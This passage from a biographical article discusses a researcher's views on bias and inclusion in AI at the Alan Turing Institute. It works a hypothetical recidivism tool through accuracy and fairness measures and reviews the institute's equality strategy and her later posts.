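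After Exploitation (2025), a British group that campaigns on the treatment of survivors, warned in May 2025 that the Data (Use and Access) Bill would make it harder for survivors to obtain the information public bodies held on them, which they may need to challenge a poor decision. It also warned that the bill would remove their right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. The bill became law the following month.

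## Views on bias and inclusion, and her roles up to 2026

Most of Mazumder's known writing on AI is joint research, so it is hard to separate her views from her colleagues'. The clearest statement under her name alone is a short foreword to the Alan Turing Institute's *Equality, diversity and inclusion strategy 2021-2024*, the institute's first plan on the subject. She wrote it as research co-chair of the advisory group that shaped the strategy, alongside the chief operating officer as co-chair. The strategy's first version dates from September 2021, and a committee of trustees approved a revised version that December.

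### How bias gets into a system

In the foreword Mazumder warns that bias "may seep into AI systems in multiple ways" and lead to discrimination. She wants researchers to prioritise diversity and inclusion throughout a system's life, which she divides into design, development, deployment and monitoring. She gives no examples, but a hypothetical tool that predicts which defendants will commit another crime could go wrong at each stage:

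- **Design:** Nobody has a record of every crime, so the designers use arrests instead. The tool then partly predicts whom the police will stop.
- **Development:** The developers train it on data from one city, and courts use it in another with a different population.
- **Deployment:** Judges overrule a low score more readily for some defendants than for others.
- **Monitoring:** Judges detain everyone with a high score, so nobody finds out which of them would have stayed out of trouble.

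An overall accuracy figure can hide such problems. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 95% of a group of 900 people and for 45% of a group of 100. It is right for 900 of the 1,000 people, so its developers can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, even though it does worse than random guessing for the smaller group.

To find this out, someone has to measure accuracy for each group separately, which means knowing who belongs to which group. This creates a tension with privacy, the other main concern of Mazumder's work at the institute. An organisation that collects no data on ethnicity or disability protects people from misuse of that data, but can't easily check whether its tools work less well for some groups.

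Mazumder also lists the make-up of AI teams and unequal access to AI's benefits among the problems. Helen Margetts, who directed the institute's public policy programme until June 2025, gave an example of unequal access in her interview with Pearson, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*. She said that people with digital skills and enough money for the best language models tend to see AI as an opportunity, while those with low incomes or poor digital access are more likely to view it negatively.

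### Fairness to whom?

The World Justice Project lists Mazumder as a participant in "Algorithms in Justice and Justice in Algorithms: Fairness to Whom?", a session at its World Justice Forum. There is no known record of what she said. The question in the title is partly mathematical, because a tool can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another.

Suppose the prediction tool flags defendants as likely to reoffend, and performs equally well by two measures in two groups of 100 people. In both groups, 75% of the people it flags do reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend. But 50 people reoffend in group A and only 20 in group B. In group A the tool flags 40 people, including 10 of the 50 who do not reoffend (20%). In group B it flags 16 people, including 4 of the 80 who do not reoffend (5%). Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged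 in group A as in group B.

This follows from a simple relationship:

false alarm rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × c

Here r is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flags that are correct, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. If v and c are the same for both groups but r differs, the false alarm rates must differ unless every flag is correct. Better engineering can reduce the gap but can't remove it while the tool still raises false alarms.

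A judge who wants a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant could call this tool fair, but a harmless defendant from group A would have good reason to disagree. Statisticians can work out how each choice harms each group, but choosing between them is a moral and legal decision. Mazumder's biographies list algorithmic fairness and the measurement of bias in databases among her research interests, but they don't specify which definition of fairness she prefers.

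### Evidence and commitments

Mazumder's foreword is a statement of purpose and cites no research. Her claim that bias can enter at many points is the easiest to support, because each route in the example above is a plausible way for a tool to go wrong. Researchers have found a similar pattern in human decisions. EDICa's *Peer review bias in the funding process* (2024) reviewed ten years of literature on research grants and found bias at all five stages of the funding process, from the wording of the call to the final decision.

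In a larger test, the Royal Statistical Society, the UK's professional body for statisticians, worked with the Turing to analyse ten years of grant records from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public research funder. Mazumder sat on the society's Council at the time, but there is no sign that she took part in the study.

UKRI's *Using statistics to better understand researcher funding outcomes*, a blog post by the chair of the study's steering committee, reports that ethnic minority researchers had 32% lower odds of success than white researchers. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 30% of white applicants succeeded, 32% lower odds would mean a success rate of about 23%. White and Chinese reviewers also appeared to give higher scores to applicants who shared their ethnicity.

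An AI model trained to predict reviewers' scores could learn that preference, even if every group were well represented in the data. Representative data is therefore not enough on its own, which supports Mazumder's case for examining a system's whole life cycle. But a gap in success rates doesn't by itself prove bias. The researchers could not tell, for example, whether previous grant winners kept winning because they were better researchers.

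The study also shows the tension between fairness and privacy. To protect applicants, EPSRC hid the names of institutions, regions and research areas from the researchers. Partly for the same reason, the researchers did not break ethnicity down further. Some groups may also have been too small for the study to detect an effect.

Mazumder's claim that inclusive practice leads to more trustworthy AI is harder to establish. The grant study offers some indirect support. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *New research from the RSS on barriers to diversity in research grant funding*, panels with at least one woman ranked female applicants above male ones, while all-male panels did the reverse. According to UKRI, having a female panellist made an 8.5% difference to women's rankings.

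This is evidence that who makes a decision can affect its outcome. It does not show which kind of panel judged the applications more accurately, and ranking grant applications differs from building software. A diverse team might notice that a tool fails for some users, but it might also miss this if nobody tests for it. EDICa found that funders had done little to evaluate their own anti-bias measures, so even in grant-making there is little evidence about which remedies work.

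Mazumder's third main point is that the burden of achieving inclusion "should not and does not" fall on under-represented groups or on a single department. The "should not" is a reasonable moral commitment, since people who face a barrier shouldn't also have to remove it in their spare time. The "does not" is doubtful if she meant it as a description of the institute, because its four network groups, which covered gender, race, disability and LGBTQ+ equality, relied on volunteers. The strategy promised the chairs of these groups a payment and a lighter workload, which suggests that the institute recognised the problem. She may simply have meant that the responsibility belongs to everyone.

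She also writes that she wants AI research to make the world safer, but she says this while discussing discrimination and exclusion. Neither the foreword nor her biographies cover catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so her view of them is unknown.

### What became of the strategy

The strategy set no numerical targets because the institute did not have good enough data about its staff and researchers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report 2021-2022* (2023) describes a six-month project to improve the data, but notes that serious problems with its quality remained. Poor data also made it harder to judge whether the strategy was working.

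Other results were mixed. The institute introduced a standard procedure for assessing how its plans might affect different groups, and by 2024 considered it established practice. It had also promised to work towards outside accreditation, but a year later found little interest in it among staff, beyond a plan to join a network of scientific organisations. In a survey of its 385 Turing Fellows, academics attached to the institute, 52% agreed that the fellowship had improved their understanding of inclusive research. The survey measured what fellows thought they had learned, so it is weak evidence that their research changed.

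Leadership was the most visible difficulty. The strategy promised more diverse leaders, and the institute planned a 2022–23 project on recruiting and promoting them. In January 2024 it appointed four science and innovation directors, all men. Members of the Turing community protested in an open letter the following month, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report 2023* (2025). The institute then tried a new way of attracting candidates for director posts and reviewed its recruitment data. Women made up 55% of the people it recruited to a research fellowship scheme in 2023–24, so the problem was greater among senior leaders than among early-career researchers.

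It would be unfair to judge Mazumder by these results, because her group could advise on the plan and check its progress, but senior managers were responsible for carrying it out. It is also unclear how long she remained co-chair. The institute counted her modern slavery project among its research on inclusion, and she probably had the most control over putting these ideas into practice in her own projects.

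### Posts outside the institute

By 2020, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Council nominations for 2020 election* (2020), Mazumder was serving on a fingerprint interpretation subgroup of the Forensic Science Regulator, the official who sets standards for forensic work in England and Wales. The subgroup's subject was close to her research on fingerprint examiners. She also sat on the senior management board of the Modern Slavery PEC, the research centre that helped fund her work on data sharing, and had served on the society's committees for law and data science.

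That autumn she was one of nine candidates for seven seats on the Royal Statistical Society's Council, whose members are the society's trustees. She won a four-year term starting in January 2021, according to the society's *Council members elected for 2021*.

EDICa, a research group on equality in British science, also has a biography of her on its website, apparently because she is or was one of its advisers. The biography dates her membership of Canada's DNA data bank committee to 2012–2018, a detail missing from the earlier record, and still describes her as a theme lead at the Turing. The page lists an intern from summer 2025, so it can't have been finalised before the middle of that year. Her entry may be much older, since it mentions "over 15 years' experience", the same figure as in her 2020 election statement.

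### The directorship and the profile of 2026

The most recent description of her work is the CDAC Network profile, which was online in August 2026. It is undated, and gives her four current positions:

- Director of Accountability, Inclusion and Rights at the Turing
- visiting faculty at the University of Cambridge
- director of Artworthy Systems
- elected trustee of the Royal Statistical Society

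The last of these was out of date by then. The Royal Statistical Society's *Introducing our new officers and trustees for 2025* lists Mazumder among the Council members stepping down at the end of 2024, when her four-year term was due to finish.

This mistake may indicate the profile's age. If the whole text was correct when written, it dates from before 2025, and she became a director at the Turing between the end of 2021, when she was still a theme lead, and the end of 2024. Alternatively, someone may have added a newer job title to an old biography and forgotten to remove the trusteeship. Either way, her post was not one of the four science and innovation directorships filled in January 2024, which all went to men. The title suggests responsibility for much the same subjects as her theme, but it is unclear what the post involved or how many people she managed.

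The other two positions are harder to check. The profile gives no department or dates for the visiting post at Cambridge, and no description of what Artworthy Systems does. No known dated source confirms either position, so both may have ended, as the trusteeship had.

In its April 2025 report, the Alan Turing Institute described a "transformation and alignment phase". Its inclusion strategy had ended, and it planned to write a new one that year, with a 12-month interim plan until then. In June, Margetts stopped being director of the public policy programme, one of the three programmes that Mazumder had said she worked across. In July the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, pressed the institute to focus on defence and national security, and in September its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation.

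A move towards defence would not necessarily have ended Mazumder's work, since the defence and security programme had helped fund the research on slavery. But it could have shifted the emphasis from supporting victims to pursuing traffickers. It is unclear what happened to her theme during these changes, or whether she still holds the directorship.
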